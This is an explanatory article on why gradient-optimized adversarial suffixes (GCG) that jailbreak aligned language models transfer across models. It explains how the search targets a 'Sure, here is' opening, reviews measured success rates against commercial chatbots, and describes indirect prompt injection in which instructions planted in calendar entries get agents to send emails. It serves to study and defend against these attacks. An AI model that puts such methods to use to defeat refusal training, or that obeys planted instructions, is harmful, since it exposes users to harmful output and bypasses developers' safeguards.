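# Why optimized adversarial suffixes transfer between independently trained language models

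## What an adversarial suffix is and what counts as transfer

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text added to the end of a harmful request to make a language model answer when it would otherwise refuse. A program finds the string by searching on a model whose parameters it can read, and the result usually looks like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. The suffix transfers if it also works on a model that was not used in the search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that suffixes found on small open models transferred to commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

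Transfer to the chatbots is surprising because other companies trained them separately. The search adjusts the string token by token to suit one model's parameters, so one would expect the result to exploit quirks of that model. Researchers have no settled explanation of why some suffixes transfer. They have also disagreed about how often it happens, partly because they use "transfer" to mean different things when they measure it.

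### How a model learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer, which often differs from one model family to the next, cuts text into them. Given a sequence of tokens $x_{1:n}$, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one, written $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$. To produce a reply, the software picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability that a reply opens with a particular string of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

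$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of unlabelled text, much of it from the web. At this stage it continues whatever text it receives and has not yet learned to refuse anything. Post-training turns it into a chat assistant. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the usual process as rounds of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and of preference optimization, in which it learns from judgements about which of several responses is better. Safety training uses either technique or both, with examples that show refusals of harmful requests and judgements that rank refusals above compliance.

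This process shifts the model's probabilities so that, after a harmful request, the tokens that begin an apology become likely and the tokens that begin an answer become unlikely. The information needed for the answer may well still be in the parameters. A suffix adds more input after the request, and if the search has gone well, that input makes the tokens that begin an answer likely again.

### How GCG finds a suffix

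Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method of Zou and colleagues, minimizes a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to open its reply with a target phrase. The phrase agrees to the request and restates it ("Sure, here is", followed by the thing asked for). Zou and colleagues scored only the opening, reasoning that a model that begins this way will probably continue. A request has many possible harmful answers, and a suffix tuned to one complete answer would be tied to that request. The target restates the request because, if it were "Sure" alone, the search could succeed with a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

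The score, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening, $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$, given the request and suffix:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

An opening with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, and one with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. The search changes the suffix but not the request.

Lowering the loss is difficult because text is discrete, so a token can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can, only swapped for another token. A suffix of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of tens of thousands give hundreds of thousands of possible single swaps, and computing the exact loss for each would take a run of the model. GCG instead computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. This gives a linear estimate of how much every possible replacement would help, and GCG shortlists the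 replacements with the best estimates. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes small changes and swapping a token is a large one, so GCG samples candidates from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get its exact loss, keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and repeats the process from there.

That procedure finds a suffix for one request on one model. To find a suffix for several requests, GCG gives each request its own affirmative opening, adds up the losses, and looks for swaps that lower the total. It can also add up losses over several models, but only if they share a tokenizer. The gradient has an entry for each token in the vocabulary, so summing two models' gradients makes sense only if each entry stands for the same token in both. For this reason, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, searched on pairs of models within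 a family but could not combine Llama 2 with Gemma or Starling. The restriction doesn't apply to a finished suffix, which is ordinary text that any tokenizer can split. Zou and colleagues report transfer to models that represent the same string by entirely different tokens.

### Universality, transfer and success rates

The literature has used "universal" inconsistently. Here it means that one suffix works on many requests to the same model. Zou and colleagues tested for this by searching for a suffix on 25 harmful requests and then trying it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests to Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and a suffix found in the same way on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 84%. Both figures are for the model on which the search ran, so they don't show whether either suffix works on other models.

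Transfer concerns whether a suffix found by searching on one model, the source, also works on another, the target. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call universality "intra-model transfer" and transfer "inter-model transfer", which distinguishes the two but can confuse a reader who sees "transfer" alone. Meade and colleagues use "universal" in their title to mean success across models, which they deny. They also found that suffixes from several fine-tuned models generalized well to unfamiliar kinds of request, which is evidence of universality across requests for those models.

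The usual measure of either property is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers when the suffix is attached. It should be compared with a baseline, because few models refuse every harmful request without a suffix. Suppose a target answers 8 of 100 harmful requests with no suffix and 20 with one. The ASR is 20%, and ΔASR, the rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, is 12 points. Baselines can vary widely between models. When Meade and colleagues gave Vicuna-7B the 100 requests in the MaliciousInstruct benchmark without a suffix, 35% of the replies were harmful, compared with none for Llama-2-7B-Chat. An ASR of 40% on this benchmark would therefore mean a ΔASR of only 5 points for Vicuna but 40 points for Llama-2.

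ΔASR is a net figure, since a suffix can also spoil some answers that the model would have given without it. In their maps of which suffix works on which request, Ball and colleagues instead leave out requests that the target answers without a suffix. If the suffix in the example preserved all 8 original answers, their rule would give 12 successes out of 92, or 13%. Meade and colleagues keep the subtraction but set negative differences to zero. This is harmless when a suffix clearly works, but when the true effect is zero, chance variation can only raise the average.

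All these numbers also depend on the judge, the rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful compliance. The crudest judge counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so even gibberish passes. Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a classifier model trained to recognize harmful content, though they concede that it does not check whether the reply is relevant to the request. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each reply from 0 to 1 for being both harmful and helpful.

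They also sampled ten replies to each input, because a model that samples its tokens can refuse once and comply the next time. They call the mean of the ten scores the attack's strength and the highest score its success. If nine replies score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09, but the input still counts as a success because 0.9 is above their threshold of 0.5. A study that takes a single reply would most likely record the same input as a failure.

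### When a failed transfer counts

A suffix that does not work on its own source model cannot test transfer, because its failure on the target would show only that the search did not find a working suffix. Angell and colleagues account for this by defining a jailbreak (any input that gets past safety training) as transferable if success on the source implies success on the target.

The condition matters in practice because searches sometimes fail. Meade and colleagues let each search run for up to 24 hours, and on some preference-optimized models it found nothing useful. Of three suffixes sought on Llama-2-13B-Chat, two drew no harmful reply to any of the 25 requests used in the search. The three suffixes' average ΔASR on that model was 4 points, which puts the third at 12. These suffixes also had no effect on other models, and it is hard to see how they could have. Meade and colleagues are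 right that such results count against the claim that GCG reliably produces suffixes that work everywhere, since an attacker who cannot find a suffix has nothing to transfer. But the two failed searches provide no data on why working suffixes transfer.

The same experiment can yield two valid transfer rates. The first divides the number of successes on the target model by the number of suffixes searched for, and measures how often an attacker can expect the method to work. The second divides the successes by the number of suffixes that worked on the source model, and is relevant to explaining why suffixes transfer. The second rate can be much higher when searches often fail.

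Deciding whether a suffix "worked on the source" also takes some care. Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They found that some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but succeeded on other requests to the same model. Testing each suffix only on its original request would have excluded these, so it is fairer to use the same set of requests on the source and the target.

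### How independent are two models?

Transfer between two copies of one model is unsurprising, but it becomes more puzzling as the source and target become more distantly related. "Independently trained" can refer to several degrees of distance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the most rigorous formal definition, along with statistical tests that use two models' parameters to tell whether one descends from the other. It defines two models as independent if their training began from separate random starting values, even if both learned from identical data or one learned from the other's outputs. This definition works for tracing parameters but is too broad for studying transfer, because shared data and copied outputs are two of the main possible explanations. A scale better suited to transfer runs roughly as follows, from closest to most distant.

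- Two models with the same base model. Different teams may have fine-tuned it separately, or one team may have cut it down to a smaller size. Meta's Llama 3.2-3B is a case of the latter: Zhu and colleagues traced its layers to particular layers of Llama 3.1-8B.
- Two models from the same family without common parameters, such as a smaller and a larger version that the developer trained separately on much the same data and put through much the same post-training.
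- A student and its teacher. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another. The two may have different designs and different starting values, but the student has learned to respond as its teacher does.
- Models from different developers who did not use each other's outputs but whose pre-training data overlap, because both gathered text from the public web.
- Models with nothing in common: separate starting values, no overlap in data, no outputs passed from one to the other, and unrelated safety training.

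The order is approximate, and a pair of models can belong in several places. For example, Vicuna's makers fine-tuned it from Meta's original LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT. Experiments on transfer from Vicuna to Llama and from Vicuna to ChatGPT therefore both involve related models, though the models are related in different ways.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether one language model derives from another. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 open models with the Llama 2 architecture and found that 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related. This proportion can't be generalized to other models, because many of the 21 were chosen for being fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, but some of the links were obscure. The tests confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. They also showed that Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-7B share some layers,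 although their architectures differ.

Distillation leaves even less of a trace, and it is common. In a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls it a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely apply to their own models. According to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*, American firms often use it for their free open-weight models, the kind researchers can run GCG on.

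Developers may also train on the outputs of another company's model without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of training on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, gathered through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). These claims come from competitors with a commercial interest, and they are disputed. After Anthropic accused Alibaba, whose laboratory makes the Qwen models, a Chinese industry researcher attributed the accusation to anxiety over technological dominance (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The number of exchanges also does not establish how much they shaped any finished model. The accusation against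 Alibaba concerns a 2026 Claude model, so it has little bearing on Qwen 2.5, the 2024 release that both Ball and colleagues and Angell and colleagues used in their experiments.

Even if we set every accusation aside, it is difficult to name two widely used chat models that meet the strict standard. Developers need vast amounts of text to train a competent model, and most of that text is on the public web. When a paper reports transfer between independently trained models, it is safest to assume only that different organizations trained them.

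### Four explanations and what each predicts

If source and target models nearly always have something in common, the question is which shared element causes suffixes to transfer. Researchers have suggested four candidates.

The idea of shared features comes from research on image classifiers. Zou and colleagues cite the proposal that models trained on similar data pick up the same non-robust features, which are input patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but that a small change can reverse. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that networks trained on similar data with similar objectives learn to map inputs to outputs in similar ways, even if their internal workings differ, so an attack on the input affects them similarly. On this account, GCG finds text patterns that have much the same effect on any model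 trained on web data.

Lineage is the narrower idea that a weakness passes from one model to another through copied parameters or imitated outputs. Zou and colleagues raised this possibility when they noticed that their suffixes, found mostly on Vicuna, worked best against the GPT models whose outputs were used to train Vicuna.

A third possible explanation is that the weakness comes from post-training. If developers teach refusal with similar examples and methods, the resulting refusals may fail in similar ways, even if the underlying pretrained models differ. Some kinds of safety training may also make a target model's refusals so brittle that suffixes from almost any source work on it, even if the source model was trained differently.

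The last and most mundane explanation is that some suffixes may contain a garbled but legible instruction, which any model that is good at following instructions will follow. Zou and colleagues noticed that a fragment of one suffix reads as a request to repeat the first sentence with an affirmative word beside it, which is nearly what the loss rewards. Other fragments made much less sense.

| Explanation | Which pairs should show transfer | In which direction | What would count against it |
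|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Models with similar pre-training data, whoever made them | Both ways, apart from differences in how easily each model gives way | Little transfer between unrelated models trained on nearly the same data, or equal transfer when the data differ widely |
| Lineage | Models with a common base; a student and its teacher | Both ways between relatives; in particular from a student to its teacher | Relatives show no more transfer than unrelated models with similar data and safety training |
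| Common post-training | Models that learned refusal from similar examples or by a similar method, even on different bases | Both ways where the training is alike; otherwise towards the model with the more brittle refusals | A change of post-training alone, on the same base model, makes no difference to transfer |
| Suffix read as an instruction | Any source, with any target that follows instructions well | Towards the model better at following instructions | Unreadable suffixes transfer as well as readable ones, or a rewording that keeps the meaning destroys the effect |

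The column on direction matters because transfer can be stronger one way than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Similarity alone can't explain this difference, since model A resembles model B exactly as much as B resembles A. The difference might come from the target, because Qwen was also the model most vulnerable to suffixes found on itself. If a comparison of model pairs ignores how easily each target breaks, a vulnerable target can seem more similar to the source model than it is.

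The explanations can also be true together, and their predictions overlap most for the model pairs that researchers have studied most. Much of the 2023 report uses Vicuna as the source and GPT-3.5 as the target. Both models presumably learned from a lot of the same web text. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies and picked up some of its refusals from them, and GPT-3.5 follows instructions well enough to act on a legible suffix. Every explanation in the table therefore predicts transfer, which makes the pair nearly useless for choosing between them. Zou and colleagues recognized this problem for lineage and proposed distilling Claude and GPT-4 into small open models, as ChatGPT had been distilled into Vicuna, then searching for suffixes on those models and checking whether success rates against Claude and GPT-4 rise.

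## The 2023 report of transfer from open to closed models

Zou and colleagues cite two searches before GCG that produced text that transferred from one language model to another. Both used OpenAI's GPT-2 as the source model. GPT-2 had no safety training, so neither search had to overcome refusals.

### Precursors on GPT-2

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for triggers, short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen kind of output regardless of the rest of the input. Their search ranked token replacements by gradient, as GCG later did. A six-token trigger found on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 produced explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 sampled continuations. The trigger's most loaded word alone did so in only 2. The same trigger was nearly as effective on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, with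 a rate of 58%. But the two models are closely related, since they are smaller and larger versions from the same developer.

Wallace and colleagues' tests on question-answering models reveal more about what is lost in transfer. These models answer by selecting a phrase from a paragraph, and a trigger inserted into the paragraph makes them select the attacker's phrase. All the models had learned from the same dataset, but they differed in architecture or in how they represented words. One trigger for "who" questions worked 48% of the time on its source model and between 4% and 22% of the time on three others. Wallace and colleagues then searched for triggers using two copies of the source model that differed only in their random starting values. Across three types of question, seven of the nine transfer rates rose and two fell, while success on the original source fell for all three types.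 Deleting any single token from the triggers also lowered success on the source, but some deletions raised it on a target, in one case from 50% to 73%. They chose those deletions by testing on that target, which inflates the 73%, but some tokens evidently helped only on the source model.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, searched for short prompts that GPT-2 would complete with a particular toxic comment. They gave 100 of the three-token prompts to davinci-002, a version of the much larger GPT-3. Zou and colleagues report that roughly half of the prompts transferred, but that figure counts every prompt for which davinci-002's completion began with the same token as GPT-2's. Davinci-002 produced the same two-token comment for 4% of the prompts and something toxic for 21%. The 21% is hard to interpret without a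 baseline, because many of the prompts were themselves strings of insults, which a model trained on web text might well continue with another insult.

### Three suffixes and five closed models

Zou and colleagues ran their transfer search three times on the same 25 harmful requests. Two runs minimized the summed loss of Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B and differed only in their random seed. The third also included Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B, two more open chat models fine-tuned from LLaMA. They kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each 500-step run and tested the three suffixes on 388 other requests.

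"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" took all its requests from AdvBench, a benchmark created for the paper. An uncensored relative of Vicuna wrote 500 harmful instructions modeled on some handwritten examples. The 388 test requests were not used in the search for suffixes, but they were much like the 25 that were, since they came from the same benchmark.

The closed target models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1 ("Claude-1" in the results) and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2. A reply counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the request, and judging this sometimes required a human. The two baselines were the request alone and the request with a plain instruction to start the reply with "Sure, here's".

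| Input (success rate over 388 requests, %) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| The three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
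| Ensemble (any of the four works) | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The Vicuna row is the clearest evidence of transfer. Its ΔASR is 32.5 points on GPT-3.5 and 26.5 points on GPT-4, for a string optimized on two small open models. Claude 2 complied with only eight of 388 requests (2.1%). The paper also shows Claude 2 complying with an especially harmful request, but in that example the researchers first engaged the model in a word game by hand, so the result cannot be attributed to the suffix alone.

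The paper became famous for the figures in the ensemble row, but it reports them inconsistently. Its introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. A later passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the table lists 86.6% and 46.9%. The numbers may come from different rounds of testing, but the paper does not explain the differences.

Zou and colleagues also tried the suffixes on open models that were not used to find them, and success came close to 100% on several. The result on Pythia-12B means little, because the plain "Sure, here's" instruction worked equally well there. On the other open models the suffixes clearly beat the instruction, although they succeeded less often on ChatGLM-6B than on most. The rates for single suffixes on these models are ambiguous, because the paper's text describes them as the maximum over three suffixes, while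 the chart's caption describes them as the average.

### How the counting raises the rates

In the ensemble row, a request counts as a success if at least one of four suffixes works on it: the three short ones or the long one made by joining them. Extra attempts push up a rate of this kind even if no single suffix gets any better. If each of $K$ suffixes works on a request with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

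$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If four suffixes each work 30% of the time, independently of one another, then at least one of them works $1-0.7^4$, or 76%, of the time. The 76% may matter to an attacker who can try all four, but it is a poor measure of how often a given suffix transfers.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the same formula to argue that the rate of succeeding at least once in many tries can't be compared with the rate of succeeding in a single try, because the two measure different things. In one of their examples, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 31% for GCG, but allowed their attack 392 sampled replies per request and GCG one. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

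The suffixes did not succeed independently of one another but tended to work on the same requests. In the table, three single suffixes succeeded against GPT-4 on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. If those successes were independent, at least one suffix would work on about 65% of requests, even if the remaining Vicuna suffix never worked. The ensemble reached only 46.9%. For GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives 93%, compared with an observed 86.6%. This overlap suggests that some requests are easier to get past a given model than others. Zou and colleagues noticed that reliability varied with the request and left the cause for future work.

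The ensemble also lacks a fair baseline, because it had four tries on the GPT models and each baseline prompt had one. The plain "Sure, here's" instruction worked on GPT-4 for 13.1% of requests. Four independent attempts at that rate would succeed 43% of the time, not far below the ensemble's 46.9%. The 43% is probably too high, since ordinary rewordings would often succeed on the same requests, as the suffixes did. But the table doesn't show how much of the ensemble's lead on GPT-4 came from optimization and how much from extra attempts. Comparing a single suffix's 34.5% with the instruction's 13.1% is much closer to fair, though the 34.5% is the better of two results.

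The attack also had more chances to succeed on PaLM-2. The researchers set the GPT and Claude models to give the same reply each time, but they left PaLM-2 on its default random settings, sampled eight replies per input and counted a success if any of them complied. The 31.7% for the Vicuna suffix is therefore the share of requests that got at least one compliant reply in eight tries. The success rate for a single reply lies between 4.7%, if all requests were equally easy, and 31.7%, if PaLM-2 always answered some requests and never answered the rest. In the ensemble, each request had up to 32 chances. These choices can inflate the effect on PaLM-2, but they can't have created it, because the baselines presumably had eight tries as well and stayed at 0.0%.

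For Claude 2 the bigger worry is the judge. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. With a true rate of zero, an FPR of 2% would produce nearly all of Claude 2's 2.1%. The zeros in the baseline rows show that the judge did not misread ordinary refusals. They don't show how it handled replies to a garbled suffix, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that such suffixes may provoke confused answers that judges wrongly mark as harmful. An error of this size would barely matter for GPT-3.5.

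A more basic limit is the number of suffixes. Testing on 388 requests measures fairly precisely how well one suffix works on one model, but three searches give little evidence of what a fourth would have produced. For example, the jump on Claude-1 from 2.6% to 37.6% could come from adding Guanaco to the search, but only one run included Guanaco and two did not, so that run may have done better by chance. Later groups that searched for fresh suffixes often found much less transfer.

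### Transfer fell as the search went on

While optimizing the suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco, Zou and colleagues tracked its loss on those two models and its success rate on closed models. At first, the loss dropped steeply and the success rate on closed models rose. Later, the loss fell only slowly, and the success rate on closed models began to decline.

They read this as a sign of possible overfitting, in which the search fits peculiarities of the four source models at the expense of what holds more widely. Some token swaps lower the loss by exploiting something many models share, and others by exploiting quirks of these four. One would expect this curve if the search used up the first kind early, leaving mostly the second, and some late swaps replaced tokens that had helped on other models. Overfitting is also consistent with the 2019 evidence that dropping tokens that mattered to the source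 model could make a trigger work better on another model.

Most of the lost transfer probably came from the change of model rather than from overfitting to the search's 25 requests, which would also hurt success on new ones. In the single-model searches, which ran for the same number of steps, success was only 2 points lower on new requests than on the original 25 for Vicuna-7B and 4 points lower for Llama-2-7B-Chat. However, the decline comes from one run, and its timing could differ in another.

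If the overfitting explanation is right, low loss on the source model is a poor guide to transfer. A suffix could then fail on a target model, however similar the two models are, because the search continued after its gains stopped transferring. Researchers who compare pairs of models need to account for this, or they may attribute differences in transfer to the models when the searches caused them.

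### The conjectures in the 2023 paper

Zou and colleagues offered several conjectures about why the suffixes transferred, but they did not test any explanation systematically. They questioned whether newer models were becoming more robust, even though the suffixes worked less often on GPT-4 and Claude 2 than on GPT-3.5. Vicuna had been fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs, and earlier work on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer better between a distilled model and its teacher than between unrelated models. The low success rate on Claude 2 might therefore reflect its distance from Vicuna more than the quality of its safety training. In a small comparison of source models, suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average transfer to closed models. The researchers also suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface was blocking some requests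 before they reached the model.

Distillation from ChatGPT would not obviously explain why the suffixes worked on Claude or Google's Bard. Zou and colleagues supposed that both differed a good deal from Vicuna in design and training, and took the suffixes' transferring to them at all as a hint that some transfer should be expected among language models trained on similar sources. They thought non-robust features might explain universality as well as transfer, since a pattern that many models have learned to rely on could also affect one model's response to many different requests.

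*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reports that readable fragments seemed to appear in suffixes more often when a search combined several requests and several models, but it calls the evidence anecdotal.

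## Later measurements of how often suffixes transfer

The 2023 report of transfer to closed models was based on three searches for suffixes. A year later, Meade and colleagues ran 63 searches, three on each of 21 sources (single models or small groups). They tested the suffixes mainly on 13 open chat models. Some suffixes transferred, but on several models almost no suffix found on other models had any effect. They later gave the study a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

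### Thirteen open models

For their closest comparison with the 2023 report, Meade and colleagues reused source models that had produced transferable suffixes in that report: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicunas together, and the two Vicunas with the two Guanacos. They ran GCG three times on each source, took the lowest-loss suffix from each run, and tested it on the same 25 AdvBench requests used in the search. Reusing the requests makes the test easier to pass, since a suffix has to work on a new model but not on new requests. The requests came from a subset that another group had picked for variety, because the full benchmark is repetitive (25 of its requests mention a bomb).

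With Llama-Guard as the judge, the mean ΔASR was zero on Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β. Meade and colleagues set negative differences to zero before averaging, so a mean of exactly zero implies that no suffix produced a net gain of even one request. A net gain of one request out of 25 would add 4 points to a single suffix's ΔASR, or 1.3 points to an average over three suffixes.

Suffixes transferred more often to other models. Those from two of the three sources had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those optimized only on Vicuna models worked on Guanaco-7B, which is also derived from LLaMA. Suffixes mostly failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B. The three models with zero transfer had all been trained with preference optimization, which Meade and colleagues think made them robust.

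They also searched for suffixes directly on the resistant models, using six individually and three pairs. None of these nine searches produced suffixes that worked on Llama2-7B-Chat or Llama2-13B-Chat, unless the search had included that model. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between those two, which the same developer released together.

That last result is not strong evidence against explanations based on similarity, because the suffixes optimized on Llama2-13B-Chat barely worked even on that model. Transfer from the 7B model to the 13B model is somewhat more informative, though the suffixes optimized on the 7B model also had a low average success rate there, and results varied widely between runs. When the search used both models at once, two of the three resulting suffixes drew no harmful reply from either.

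Meade and colleagues call GCG unreliable on these models because most runs failed to find a good suffix, and they call transfer inconsistent because suffixes from one source did not work on a majority of other models. They say they are not claiming that no transferable suffix exists for the resistant models. They add that a ΔASR of 20 points on a new model would be substantial, since most of their suffixes had a ΔASR of about 50 points or less on the models where they were found.

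On closed models, the researchers reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The evidence they cite for GPT-3.5 uses the older keyword judge, which checks for stock refusal phrases, rather than Llama-Guard.

### A test that left out the failed searches

Testing only suffixes that worked on the source model avoids the problem of weak suffixes. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) did this in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* for indirect prompt injection, a related attack on AI agents, which are language models that use software tools on a person's behalf. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry, hoping the agent will obey it. The researchers used GCG to find garbled text to place before and after the instruction. Their loss rewarded replies that opened with a phrase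 such as "I will email", followed by the attacker's message.

This task differs from eliciting harmful answers in ways that affect what the results mean. Sending a short email is harmless, so there may be no refusal to overcome. The agent's error is to treat a stranger's text as an instruction. For the attack to succeed, the agent must also call the right tool with the right details, so a model too weak to do this will look robust. The attacker's goal appears in plain words between the two pieces of garbled text, so an agent that readily follows instructions might carry it out even without the garbled text. Success is easier to measure, though, because a program checks whether the email was sent.

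Hofer and colleagues searched for adversarial strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tested them on seven other models. They used 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, tuning some strings to a single combination and others to many at once. They kept only attacks that had succeeded at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B.

| Model | ASR, strings tuned to one task (%) | ASR, strings tuned to many tasks (%) |
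|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

The selection made a large difference because GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B only 23% to 24% of the time over the full set of 80 combinations. An unfiltered test would have included many attacks that had never worked anywhere. Without them, transfer within the Qwen family is easy to see, but transfer to other developers' models is still rare.

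The strings tuned to many tasks succeeded less often than the specialized ones on the source model, but more often on every Qwen relative. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three quarters of their source success rate, compared with two fifths for the specialized strings. This fits the suspicion from 2023 that a search can overfit. A string that has to work on many tasks can depend less on the details of any one task, and some of those details may also be peculiar to the source model.

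The rates within the family probably overstate transfer, because they include attacks that would have succeeded with the plain instruction alone. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction worked about 25% of the time on workplace-chat tasks and 20% on banking tasks, though almost never on office or travel tasks. If the larger Qwen models follow it about as often, a noticeable part of the 22% to 36% is not due to the garbled text. The same doubt applies to the 7.7% on Gemini. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Gemini may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other commercial models do, but it may just be more likely to follow instructions that it finds in a document.

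GPT-5 was hard to attack even with a method that could query it directly. Hofer and colleagues also tried TAP, in which one language model writes injections in ordinary English and revises them after seeing how the agent responds. Its average success rate against GPT-5 was below 5%. Differences between Qwen and GPT-5 therefore can't fully explain the near-zero success rate of strings from Qwen.

Hofer and colleagues also replaced the gradient's suggestions in GCG with random ones, and the search did about as well, scoring roughly 33% on two of the four groups of tasks, against 25% with the gradient. If gradients help so little on this problem, GCG may be missing better attacks, some of which might transfer.

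### Do stronger searches transfer more?

GCG can also discard good suffixes because it selects the candidate with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, examined the discarded candidates and found many that worked despite having a higher loss than the suffix GCG kept. They also found that some suffixes with a very low loss failed.

This happens because the loss is summed over the whole affirmative opening, so good scores on later tokens can outweigh a bad score on the first. Suppose the opening has twenty tokens. With suffix A, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.1 and each later token 0.99, for a total loss of about 2.5. With suffix B, every token has a probability of 0.85, for a loss of about 3.3. GCG therefore selects A. But a model that always picks the most likely token will probably begin its reply to A with "Sorry", and the later tokens' high probabilities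 apply only if the reply has already begun with "Sure". Under B, the model begins with "Sure" and continues with the rest of the opening.

Liao and Sun tested 30 AdvBench requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the lowest-loss suffix worked for 20% of them. When they counted a request as answered if any candidate from its search worked, the rate rose to 77%. On Vicuna-7B, it rose from 93% to 100%. Much of the increase comes from allowing a very large number of tries. Still, Meade and colleagues kept only the lowest-loss suffix from each run, so they may have discarded working suffixes from some of their Llama 2 searches.

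Liao and Sun then trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on the successful suffixes, which can write hundreds of new ones for any request in a few seconds. They report that its suffixes transfer to closed models, with a 99% success rate on the January 2024 release of GPT-3.5 when a plain phrase such as "Sure, here is" was added. They judged success fairly strictly, requiring each reply to pass a keyword check and be rated harmful by a classifier, and for OpenAI's models they added GPT-4 as a further judge.

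As in the 2023 ensemble, however, a request counts as a success if any one of the suffixes gets an answer, so the success rate can be much higher than the share of suffixes that work. With 200 suffixes per request, the paper reports a 99% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models on which the training suffixes had worked, but on average only about 11 of the 200 suffixes (between 5% and 6%) succeeded.

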